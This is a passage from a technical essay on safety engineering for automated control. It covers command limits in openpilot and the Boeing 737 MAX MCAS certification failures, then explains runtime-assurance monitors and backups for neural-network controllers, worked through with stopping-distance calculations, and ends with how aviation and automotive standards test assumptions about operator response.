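In the lane-keeping example from the first section, the driver had 0.9 metres to spare and needed 2.2 seconds to respond. A steering fault at openpilot's limit would move the car that far in about 0.85 seconds. A driver holding the wheel would feel such a hard pull sooner than a slow drift, but would still have very little time to respond. The limit makes a fault easier to survive but does not meet the standard the FAA set for the 737 MAX, because safety still depends on a quick reaction.

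A much tighter limit would make the system less useful. To double the time to 1.8 seconds, engineers would have to cut the sideways acceleration to a quarter, or about 0.6 metres per second squared. At 100 kilometres per hour on a flat road, the car could then follow only curves with a radius of at least 1,250 metres, compared with about 310 metres at the present limit, so it would run wide on many ordinary bends.

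One published version of the code for Toyota cars limits acceleration commands to 1.5 metres per second squared, below the safety limit of 2, and braking commands to 3.5. These limits are suitable for following other traffic but not for an emergency stop.

Because openpilot is open source, users can change these limits. comma.ai tells people who publish modified versions not to disable or weaken the checks on excessive commands. It bans publishers who break its rules, and their users, from its servers.

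### When a limit makes the function too weak

Limiting a function enough to keep it from doing harm may also leave it too weak to do its job. How much this matters depends on what happens without the function.

MCAS exists to meet FAA handling rules, which require the control column to become heavier as a pilot pulls towards a stall or into a tight turn, so that it is harder to go too far by accident. Without MCAS, the MAX's column would feel lighter in these conditions than the rules allow. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's stall behaviour was unacceptable with the Speed Trim System alone. The old limit of 0.6 degrees would have made a false activation much safer, but it would have allowed only about a quarter of the tail movement that Boeing thought necessary.

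Losing MCAS appears to be much less serious than having it act wrongly. Boeing classed its loss as a minor failure. The panel noticed nothing unsafe in high-speed simulator turns without MCAS, and Boeing found nothing unsafe in flight, in turns of up to about twice the force of gravity with the Speed Trim System off. These tests were limited, and the panel wanted the FAA to consider warning crews that they have less margin after a shutdown. The results still support Boeing's choice to let MCAS keep 2.5 degrees for a single event and to shut it down if the total grows too large.

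Automatic emergency braking has much less room for this kind of compromise. Suppose a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour detects a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it at up to 9 metres per second squared. The table compares four possible limits, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure. The last column shows the effect each would have during two seconds of phantom braking.

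| Limit on the braking | Speed at impact in a real emergency | Speed lost in a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 metres per second squared | 42 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 5 metres per second squared | 32 km/h | 36 km/h |
| 9 metres per second squared, for one second at most | 28 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 9 metres per second squared, with no time limit | No impact | 60 km/h, a complete stop |

Limiting the duration of braking works better here than limiting deceleration to 5 metres per second squared, because the car hits the obstacle at a lower speed and loses less speed in a false alarm. But harder braking gives a driver close behind less time to react. Only the system with no time limit avoids the collision, but it does the most harm in a false alarm.

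Regulators have to some extent accepted the risk that a faulty command will make a car brake hard. UN Regulation No. 152 requires emergency braking systems to command a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. The driver can interrupt the braking, but may need a second or more to see that the road is clear. Tightly limiting how hard the system can brake would defeat its purpose, so its safety depends mainly on whether it identifies obstacles correctly.

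## Monitoring controllers that were learned from data

In many modern cars, a neural network detects obstacles on the road, and in some it also controls steering and braking. The checks that protect the redesigned 737 MAX are much less useful against errors in such a network. Two computers running identical copies of the network on the same camera image will calculate the same command even when it is wrong, so comparing their outputs can reveal a hardware fault but not an error in what the network learned.

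A second network with a different design would make some different mistakes. But if engineers trained both on the same recordings, both would probably do badly in situations missing from the recordings, and a vote could fail as it did with the frozen sensors at Perpignan.

Engineers also can't check a network's command against a written rule, because there isn't one. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that learned components undermine what software engineers normally rely on, such as explicit specifications and independently checkable results. They add that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole machine will behave correctly.

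A monitor can check whether the machine could still reach safety after carrying out a learned controller's command. For example, it is much easier to write a formula for whether a car can still stop before the lorry ahead than for when it should change lanes.

### Keeping a trusted backup ready

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts:

- a learned controller, which normally operates the machine
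- a backup controller that engineers can verify, such as one that brakes to a stop in its lane
- a monitor, which measures the machine's state many times a second
- a switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces the design to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control systems safely while they run. The untrusted part was then new software in general, and a neural network can take the same role. Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for any design in which a trusted monitor can replace or change an untrusted controller's command.

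Runtime assurance is attractive because nobody has to prove the network safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the network. They also warn that runtime assurance is meant to add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not to replace it. A car whose backup brakes hard every few minutes would endanger the traffic behind it, even if each stop were justified.

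### When the monitor has to switch

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and its reading may be wrong by up to 5 metres.

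| What uses up the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before the brakes respond | 20 × 0.5 | 10 |
| Braking to a stop | 20² ÷ (2 × 5) | 40 |
| Travel between two checks | 20 × 0.1 | 2 |
| Possible error in the sensor reading | | 5 |
| Total | | 57 |

The monitor should switch to the backup when the measured distance falls to 57 metres, almost three seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. The backup needs 50 metres to stop the car, and the other 7 allow for sensor error and the gap between checks. If the monitor waited until 40 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at 36 kilometres per hour, even without either problem.

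The figure of 57 metres assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes respond. If the learned controller could be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time, the monitor would have to switch at about 62 metres. On a wet road that allowed only 3 metres per second squared of braking, it would have to switch at about 84 metres. A monitor that still switched at 57 metres on that road could let the car hit the obstacle at about 45 kilometres per hour.

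Other backups need different formulas. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, analysed a drone meeting another head-on, for instance between tall buildings. Their backup controller moves the drone sideways, and it has to take over unless the gap is greater than

*D* + 2*V*<sub>max</sub>(*τ* + √(2*D* ÷ *A*))

where *D* is the required separation, *V*<sub>max</sub> the top speed of each drone, *A* the sideways acceleration and *τ* the longest time between checks. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by *D*. With a separation of 20 metres, a top speed of 15 metres per second, an acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a check every half second, that time is 4 seconds. The drones could close 135 metres in 4.5 seconds, so the backup has to take over at 155 metres.

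The NASA team used theorem-proving software to prove that this rule keeps the drones apart whatever the learned controller does, as long as it respects the speed limit and *τ* is shorter than the sideways manoeuvre. The proof is about a mathematical model, so it doesn't cover effects such as wind unless someone adds them to the model.

In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) distinguish two timing properties that designers must prove. The monitor has to check often enough that the machine can't go from safe to unrecoverable between checks, and the backup has to bring the risk back down within a limited time. If designers prove only the second, the backup could still take over too late.

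#### Giving each check a deadline

For complicated machines, a check can take too long to run at every cycle. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) describes a way to work out in advance how long a check's result stays valid. The paper also covers what happens when a new result is late or the check rejects the command, with a fallback as the last resort.

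At 100 metres from the obstacle, the car has 43 metres left before the backup must take over. If it can't exceed 20 metres per second, the last check remains valid for 43 ÷ 20 = 2.15 seconds. If a new check takes 0.3 seconds, the computer must start it within 1.85 seconds. If no new result arrives in time, the backup takes over, even though nothing has shown the learned controller to be wrong.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) presents a method for choosing the best moment to switch to a recovery manoeuvre in robots that work close to their physical limits. The method certifies the manoeuvre, then weighs how well the robot could recover, how much better that would be than carrying on, and how abrupt the change would be. It excludes any switching time after the robot has left the certified region, even if the robot is predicted to return. This restriction is sensible because relying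 on the return would mean trusting the controller that the monitor supervises.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching to full braking is abrupt, and the learned controller may be only slightly wrong. Some monitors therefore adjust its command just enough to keep the machine safe. They often use a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) that turns the machine's state *x* into one number. The number is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The monitor allows a command *u* only if

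d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

where d*h*/d*t* is how fast *h* would change under that command and *α* is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, *h* is zero and may not fall at all. Of all the commands that satisfy the inequality, the monitor picks the one closest to what the learned controller asked for.

For many machines, the motion has the form d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, and the condition becomes

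∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

Here ∇*h* describes how *h* changes with each part of the state. Because *u* appears only once and isn't squared, a computer can usually find the closest allowed command quickly.

For the car, let *d* be the distance to the obstacle and *v* the speed. Leaving out the delays and the sensor error, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, the distance left over after full braking. With *u* as the acceleration, the inequality works out as

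*u* ≤ 5(*αh*/*v* − 1)

The table uses *α* = 0.5 per second. In each row, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

| Distance to the obstacle | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 60 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 80 metres | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 metres | 20 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
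| 40 metres | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Under the same assumptions, a Simplex monitor would do nothing until 40 metres and then brake fully. The barrier function starts braking earlier and more gently. A larger *α* brings it closer to the Simplex behaviour. With *α* = 1, for example, the car could still hold its speed at 60 metres.

Smooth corrections can hide a fault, much as the autopilot on Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 hid the uneven thrust. If the network tried to accelerate towards an obstacle and the monitor corrected it, a passenger would notice only that the car slowed comfortably. Designers should have the monitor record every correction and warn the operator if corrections become large or frequent.

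The inequality also has to leave at least one command the machine can carry out. Using the distance alone, *h* = *d*, would not work, because *d* is still positive for the first section's car, which is two feet from the wall and can no longer stop. Finding a good *h* is straightforward for a car on a straight road but much harder for a walking robot.

### Checking a backup plan before each command

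*Planning to Stop* (2026) contrasts barrier functions, which restrict the next command, with methods that check a whole planned path ending in a safe backup. An early version is the Black-Box Simplex Architecture, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, designed for cases where nobody can verify the backup controller in advance either. It repeats these steps:

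1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as parked at the side of the road.
3. A decision module predicts what the plan would do. If the machine would stay safe throughout, the module stores the plan and the machine carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the prediction takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

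The machine always has a safe plan stored, because only another safe plan can replace it. The machine therefore stays safe even if both controllers are wrong, provided that it starts with a safe plan, the module checks plans correctly and the model of the machine is accurate. The backup controller can be a neural network too, since its plans have no effect until they pass the check.

In the car example, each plan would follow the learned controller for 0.1 seconds and then brake. At a measured distance of 58 metres, the car would travel 2 metres before the backup took over, leaving 56. It needs 55 metres (50 to stop and 5 for sensor error), so the plan passes. At the next check, the new plan would leave only 54 metres, so the module rejects it and the car brakes.

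A good module must keep the system safe and let a competent controller work undisturbed. Mehmood's team notes that safety alone is easy to achieve, because a module that rejected every plan would be safe. In one of the team's simulations, 15 F-16 aircraft crossed a circle at the same time. Two collided when neural networks flew them directly, but all the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart when the module checked the networks' plans.

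Having several backups can give the learned controller more freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a monitor that accepts a command if any one of several backups could recover from it, trying the fastest first. Suppose the car could also swerve 2 metres sideways at 4 metres per second squared. That takes one second, or 20 metres of travel, so with the same allowances the monitor could wait until 37 metres instead of 57. But it would first have to confirm that the space beside the car was empty, and that check could be wrong.

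### Giving control back

The redesigned 737 MAX software keeps MCAS off for the rest of the flight after a fault. A learned driving controller that mishandles one unusual junction, however, may work properly on the next road, so engineers often want the backup to return control to it.

If the car's monitor switched to the backup at 57 metres and back at 58, control could pass back and forth several times a second. Slagel and colleagues use a separate condition for returning control. In the head-on example, the learned controller regains control only after the other drone has passed and is more than the required separation behind. They prove that the drone stays safe and that the backup can bring it back to a state where the learned controller is allowed to fly it.

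Even with a separate condition, the machine could alternate between controllers forever without making progress. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) rules this out for controllers trained to reach a goal. The method uses a number that measures how far the machine is from finishing, and each recovery must reduce that number by more than a rejected action can raise it. If a recovery subtracts at least 3 and a rejected action adds at most 1, each round lowers the number by at least 2, so a machine that starts at 20 can go through only about ten rounds.

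Such a proof assumes that the machine still works as its model predicts. A damaged sensor or a loose steering joint will still be there when the learned controller regains control, so it would be wise to let the controller do so only a few times before somebody inspects the machine.

### A monitor for the safety certificate

For complicated machines, engineers may have to learn the safety formula from data too, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as the controller. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests such a formula while the machine runs.

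Unlike with *h*, higher values of their formula *B* indicate more danger. *B* is never negative, and is at least 1 in unsafe states. If the expected value of *B* never rises from one step to the next, the machine will stay safe with a probability of at least 1 − *B*(*x*<sub>0</sub>), where *x*<sub>0</sub> is its starting state. For example, if *B* starts at 0.05, the probability is at least 95 per cent. *B* may rise by chance at some steps, but if it keeps rising, the guarantee probably no longer holds.

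The monitor treats each step as a bet against the formula. It begins with a score of 1 and updates it with

*M*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *M*<sub>*t*</sub> × (1 + *λ*<sub>*t*</sub>*δ*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

where *δ* is the latest change in *B* and *λ* is the size of the bet, chosen before the change is known. If the formula is valid, the score isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/*p* is at most *p*. An alarm at 10 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 10 per cent per run, however often the monitor looks. If the score grew by a quarter at each step, it would pass 10 after 11 steps.

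#### What the robot experiment found

Cao's team tested the monitor on a robot arm in the LIBERO simulator. A pre-trained neural network called π0.5 moved the arm in response to camera images and written instructions. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced six faults, including commands rotated by 90 to 180 degrees and a steady push on the hand, for a total of 180 faulty runs. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

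| Result in the 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm | After correcting the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 46.11% | 10.56% | 0.56% |
| Task completed | 6.67% | 5.56% | 56.11% |

The stop reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19. Completed tasks also fell slightly, from 12 to 10, as one would expect, because a locked arm can't finish its task. The correction in the last column worked by observing how the faulty arm responded to commands and adjusting later commands to compensate.

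In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds, before enough evidence had built up to trigger an alarm. In one slower run, the alarm came at step 154, and without the stop the arm would have left the workspace at step 206, about 2.6 seconds later.

To catch more faults early, the team had lowered the alarm threshold at the start of each run. This weakened the guarantee by raising the limit on false alarms, by their formula, from 10 per cent to about 27 per cent. None of the runs without faults set off an alarm. With the standard threshold, the stop would have left 22.22 per cent of the faulty runs unsafe, about twice as many as with the lowered one.

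These results have two limitations. The faults either changed the network's commands after it issued them or pushed the arm, so the experiment did not test a network that misinterpreted its input. The monitor also received 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions. A real robot would have to estimate many of these from its sensors.

The monitor can also raise an alarm when no accident is about to happen, because the formula can stop being valid while the system is still in its safe region. In one of the team's simpler simulations, it raised an alarm in 47.27 per cent of runs, although none became unsafe.

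### Commands that are safe for now but wrong for the journey

A monitor checks only the requirements its designers wrote down. A car can keep its lane and its distance while driving into a closed area. Tsai and Hariri tested this kind of fault in highway-env, a driving simulator. They altered high-level driving commands so that the car skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted zones or used up its fuel allowance before reaching the goal.

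Monitors that checked only for collisions and road position detected none of these faults. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its 108 journeys, and adding a Simplex monitor for ordinary driving safety did not change that figure. A monitor that predicted several steps ahead and also checked the journey's requirements raised it to 73 per cent.

Another monitor checked the journey's requirements only at the present moment. It detected 41 per cent of the faults, but only 44 per cent of journeys were completed. It reacted only once a requirement had been broken, which was often too late to save the journey.

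In most of these tests, the commands came from a written rule. Tsai and Hariri also ran a small trial of 36 journeys in which the commands came from a neural network trained by trial and error. The success rate rose from 28 to 75 per cent with the new monitor. The uncertainty is about 15 percentage points either way, so the exact figures mean little, but chance would not easily explain the improvement.

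The backup had taken over in all 30 journeys that failed with the new monitor. It usually slowed down and kept its lane, which was not enough. In 24 of these journeys, the car also broke one of the ordinary driving-safety limits. A better detector would have helped in some cases, but most needed a backup that could plan a new route or cope with dense traffic.

### What the monitor can trust

If the monitor gets its distance readings from the network it supervises, the 57-metre rule fails when the network doesn't detect an obstacle. The monitor then has no distance to compare with 57 metres, and the car drives on. The monitor therefore needs distance readings from a source independent of the network, such as a radar.

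If a safe situation and an unsafe one can produce the same readings, a monitor cannot tell them apart, whatever software it runs, and must either interrupt a safe machine or miss an unsafe one (Al-Eryani, 2026). *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* makes this argument for mobile phone networks, where an attacker may falsify some of the measurements, but the reasoning also applies to broken sensors.

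To withstand *q* false measurements, the monitor must be able to work out the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2*q* measurements. If each sensor measures distance directly, tolerating one false reading takes three sensors, because the monitor can't tell which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong. Al-Eryani proves that the condition is necessary with or without noise, and sufficient when the measurements contain no noise.

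However, the monitor only has to establish whether the car can still stop. That depends on the distance and the speed, not on whether the obstacle is a lorry or a bus. The monitor's task is therefore easier than the network's, and a simple sensor may be enough.

Suppose a camera measures the distance to an obstacle as 80 metres and a radar measures it as 50. A cautious monitor brakes because one of the readings is below the 57-metre threshold. This protects against hitting the obstacle, but it lets a single faulty radar cause phantom braking. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a perception network should report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, instead of passing on a confident guess. The designer still has to decide how the monitor should respond to "unknown".

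The allowance for sensor error may also need to change with conditions. Five metres could be right on a clear day and too little in fog. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) adjusts such an allowance while the machine runs. It permits a command only if

*ĥ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *Q̂*

where *ĥ* is the predicted safety margin and *Q̂* is an allowance based on the errors in earlier predictions. If the car expects to stop 3 metres short of the obstacle and the allowance is 2 metres, the command passes. If fog raises the allowance to 4 metres, the same command fails. The method also takes account of how costly violations are. But it learns from errors that have already happened, so it may respond too slowly to a sudden bank of fog.

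### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Another kind of monitor looks for sensor readings unlike those in the training data. It may measure how far a camera image is from the training images, or how much several networks disagree about it. These measures are useful because networks tend to be less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't show how dangerous the situation is.

A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs raises a needless alarm when the controller safely passes a brightly painted bus unlike any in its training data, but raises none when the controller misjudges an ordinary grey car on an ordinary road.

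Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector flags 2 per cent of images as unfamiliar, and that the network is wrong on 10 per cent of those and on 0.1 per cent of the rest. The network is a hundred times as likely to make a mistake on a flagged image as on an unflagged one. But 90 per cent of the alarms are needless. About a third of all mistakes also occur without an alarm, because most images are unflagged.

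Slowing down is often a better response to such an alarm than braking hard. At 10 metres per second, the car in the example needs only 21 metres to stop instead of 57, including the same allowances, which leaves the monitor much more time to check whether the danger is real. The distance check can keep running, since it doesn't depend on whether the scene is familiar.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses unlabelled data to estimate what kind of change has occurred. In a separate step, the system obtains the correct answers for a small number of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current risk. This is a sound way to decide whether a network needs retraining, but the correct answers arrive too late to decide whether a car should brake now.

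### Evidence from outside the simulator

The best documented deployment of runtime assurance is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has flown since 2014 and rescued an unconscious student pilot over Arizona in 2016. It shows that a monitor can wait until late in a dive and still recover a real aircraft. This supports the switching method, but because the system supervises a human pilot, it provides little evidence about how often a neural network would need to be overridden or whether its monitor would have good enough readings.

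The openpilot system described in the previous section is closer to the subject, because a neural network helps drive real cars while a separate device limits its commands. However, those limits are fixed and do not account for obstacles. The system has no backup controller to steer or brake for an obstacle, so the driver has to take over.

Most work on full Simplex designs for learned controllers remains in simulation. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* describes neural networks controlling microgrids (small local power networks), tested on a real-time simulator also used in the power industry. On average, the monitor switched to the backup controller only a few control periods before the learned controller would have broken a safety limit. This suggests that the monitor did not interfere too early, but it leaves little margin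 if the model's error is larger than the designers allowed for.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a monitoring design for a camera-based network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the centre line of a runway. Runway tracking is a promising place to start because the task is narrow, the aircraft is on the ground, and at low speed a backup that only brakes would often be good enough. An aircraft in the air can't just brake to a stop, so its backup has to be able to keep flying.

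## Testing, certification and training for operator response

If a machine has no backup controller to take over, its designers have to rely on a human operator. Before any operator meets a real fault, they have to assume how quickly and how well that person will respond. This assumption affects how dangerous they consider the fault, and therefore how much protection they build in. If they are too optimistic, operators get a harder task and fewer safeguards.

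### From an assumed response to a severity class

Aircraft manufacturers rate the consequences of each possible failure in a functional hazard assessment. The worse the consequences, the rarer the failure has to be. These are the usual limits for airliners:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
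| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

A function can depend on a single sensor if the worst effect of a wrong reading is only major, but not if it could be catastrophic.

According to the NTSB, Boeing classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the tail as far as it could. Boeing told the agency that it had relied on four assumptions, which it applied to the flight controls of all its models:

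- Crews readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce a heavy control force, for example by trimming.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

The third assumption matches the FAA's flight-test guide, in which the agency told manufacturers that heavy control forces would not last because the pilot would trim them away. But the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had to hold such a force for minutes.

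MCAS's hazard rating was too low to require a second angle-of-attack sensor, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

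An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the crew. Suppose a false high reading occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, which is just acceptable for a major failure. If one crew in ten fails to recover, the rate of fatal accidents is

0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million flight hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail. Simulator tests can't realistically establish such a low figure. Even if 1,000 crews took part and all recovered, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A second sensor is a much easier way to reduce the risk.

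### What Boeing's tests left out

Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail's movement but not the alerts that a false sensor reading would cause. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a pilot can physically overcome the movement, but it can't show whether a pilot will recognise the problem, because the cause also determines which alerts the pilot faces at the same time.

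Boeing's engineers discussed the missing alerts but drew the wrong conclusion. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed MCAS working against his trim during a low-speed manoeuvre. An engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague saw that the aircraft could gradually end up badly out of trim if the pilot fought MCAS, but did not consider this a safety issue.

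At a review meeting that month, participants decided that a redesign was unnecessary. According to their notes, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, other systems such as the stick shaker would also react to a faulty reading, and MCAS was "small in comparison". They therefore treated the stick shaker as a reason to worry less about MCAS, although crews also had to deal with it while MCAS moved the tail.

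#### The test pilot who took more than ten seconds

The committee also found that Boeing had evidence as early as November 2012 that a pilot could respond slowly. Two Boeing pilots had encountered a runaway stabilizer in the simulator during a wind-up turn, a turn that gets steadily tighter. One pilot, with help from a colleague, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and judged the result catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

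An engineer then asked whether the fault should count as hazardous or catastrophic, given that some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing classified it as hazardous for this type of manoeuvre, assuming that crews would have training and work as a team. It recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf worked on those documents or received copies, but Boeing found no record that anyone had sent the documents to the FAA.

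The Boeing documents that the committee quotes describe a test during a demanding turn, in which the runaway continued until the pilot stopped it. The committee describes this test as a failure to respond in time to MCAS, but MCAS acted in pulses, and the accident crews could interrupt each one with the thumb switches, so ten seconds was not a deadline for them.

The test is still important because it shows that the severity class depended on how quickly the pilot responded. In ten seconds at MCAS's rate, a runaway would move the tail by 2.7 degrees, two and a half times as far as in four seconds. Michael Teal, the MAX's former chief project engineer, told the committee he had always known that a trim runaway would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. Boeing needed to know how many pilots would intervene too late, and it could not learn that from a test with two pilots.

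### What the NTSB asked for in 2019

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that can accompany a fault, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other US-certified airliners.
3. Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to consider the same step.
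4. Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
6. Set design standards for systems that help crews see which failure or action matters most.
7. Require such systems on airliners.

By 2026, progress was clearest on the first recommendation. Boeing had redesigned MCAS, and the FAA had changed the checklists and training before allowing the MAX to fly again. The evidence on the others is mostly indirect. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, lists four older NTSB recommendations that it addresses but none of the seven from 2019. It mainly deals with hidden failures, such as a broken backup that nobody notices until the main system fails too. The FAA may have acted on the seven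 in other ways.

Work on better methods has begun. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the FAA, examines how crews deal with systems that fail or behave unexpectedly. GAMA (2023), a manufacturers' association, sorted the human-factors recommendations that followed the accidents into twelve topics, including pilot response time and the choice of representative test pilots. It then submitted its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) to regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil.

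A European certification memorandum, summarised in IFAirworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, gives manufacturers a structured method for checking their assumptions about crews. It also covers how crews recognise and diagnose a failure, steps that Boeing's tests largely bypassed.

### What the 2020 law changed

The US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that operates an important flight control without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. They must also disclose failures they expect to have hazardous or catastrophic results. The law would make it much harder for a company to keep a finding like the one from 2012 to itself.

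The act also requires new airliner designs to have an alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first, which is close to what the NTSB wanted. In 2022, Congress exempted two later models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, but required Boeing to add a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

The law also affected guidance on safety assessments. As Congress instructed, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts more emphasis than the 1988 version it replaced on documenting certain failures and how long pilots take to respond to them. Under the old guidance, manufacturers could more easily leave assumptions about reaction time unstated.

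Manufacturers can rely on the crew to respond to detected failures. The FAA's 1988 advisory circular, *AC 25.1309-1A*, listed crew procedures after a detected failure among its fail-safe design principles, and the new version has a section on crew action. This guidance is voluntary, and manufacturers may show by other means that they meet the regulations. A documented response time can still be wrong, so regulators need to ask who took part in the tests, whether they expected the fault, and which alerts were active.

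### How carmakers test the same assumption

Carmakers can expect drivers to have much less training. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires carmakers to state how many people they expect to cope with a fault. Engineers rate each fault by how badly it could injure someone, how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and its controllability, meaning how likely the driver or others nearby are to avoid the harm.

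The three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The table shows the level for a fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation.

| Controllability class | People expected to avoid the harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | None required |
| C1 | At least 99 per cent | B |
| C2 | 90 to 99 per cent | C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 per cent | D |

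Random hardware faults may cause the dangerous behaviour no more than about once in 100 million hours of operation at level D, and once in 10 million at level C. Rating drivers' ability to respond one class too high can therefore make the permitted rate ten times higher.

To test controllability, engineers can put ordinary drivers in a simulator or on a closed track and introduce a fault without warning, such as the steering pulling to one side for a second. The engineers decide beforehand what counts as a pass, for example staying in the lane. Each driver should experience the fault only once, because they will expect it the next time.

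The standard suggests that 20 valid results can give a basic indication. If only 86 per cent of all drivers could cope, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all pass is

0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05

Twenty passes out of 20 therefore support a pass rate of at least about 86 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, slightly short of class C2. Showing 90 per cent at the same confidence would take 29 consecutive passes, and showing 99 per cent would take 299. In practice, engineers combine small tests with expert judgement, especially for C1.

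This method has an advantage over Boeing's four assumptions because it requires engineers to estimate how many people will fail. But drivers in a test know someone is watching them, and they have usually been driving for minutes rather than hours. A driver who has supervised a reliable system all afternoon may react much later. If a car allows its driver to stop watching the road, engineers can't reasonably count on a quick response.

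ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. A neural network can also steer wrongly when nothing has malfunctioned, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that danger. The tests with drivers are useful in both cases because the driver has to respond to the same steering wheel movement.

### Training for the fault as it will appear

An instructor can create a realistic exercise by making the simulated sensor fail, which then triggers the alerts and the tail movement. If the instructor only moves the tail, the trainees practise the easier task that Boeing tested.

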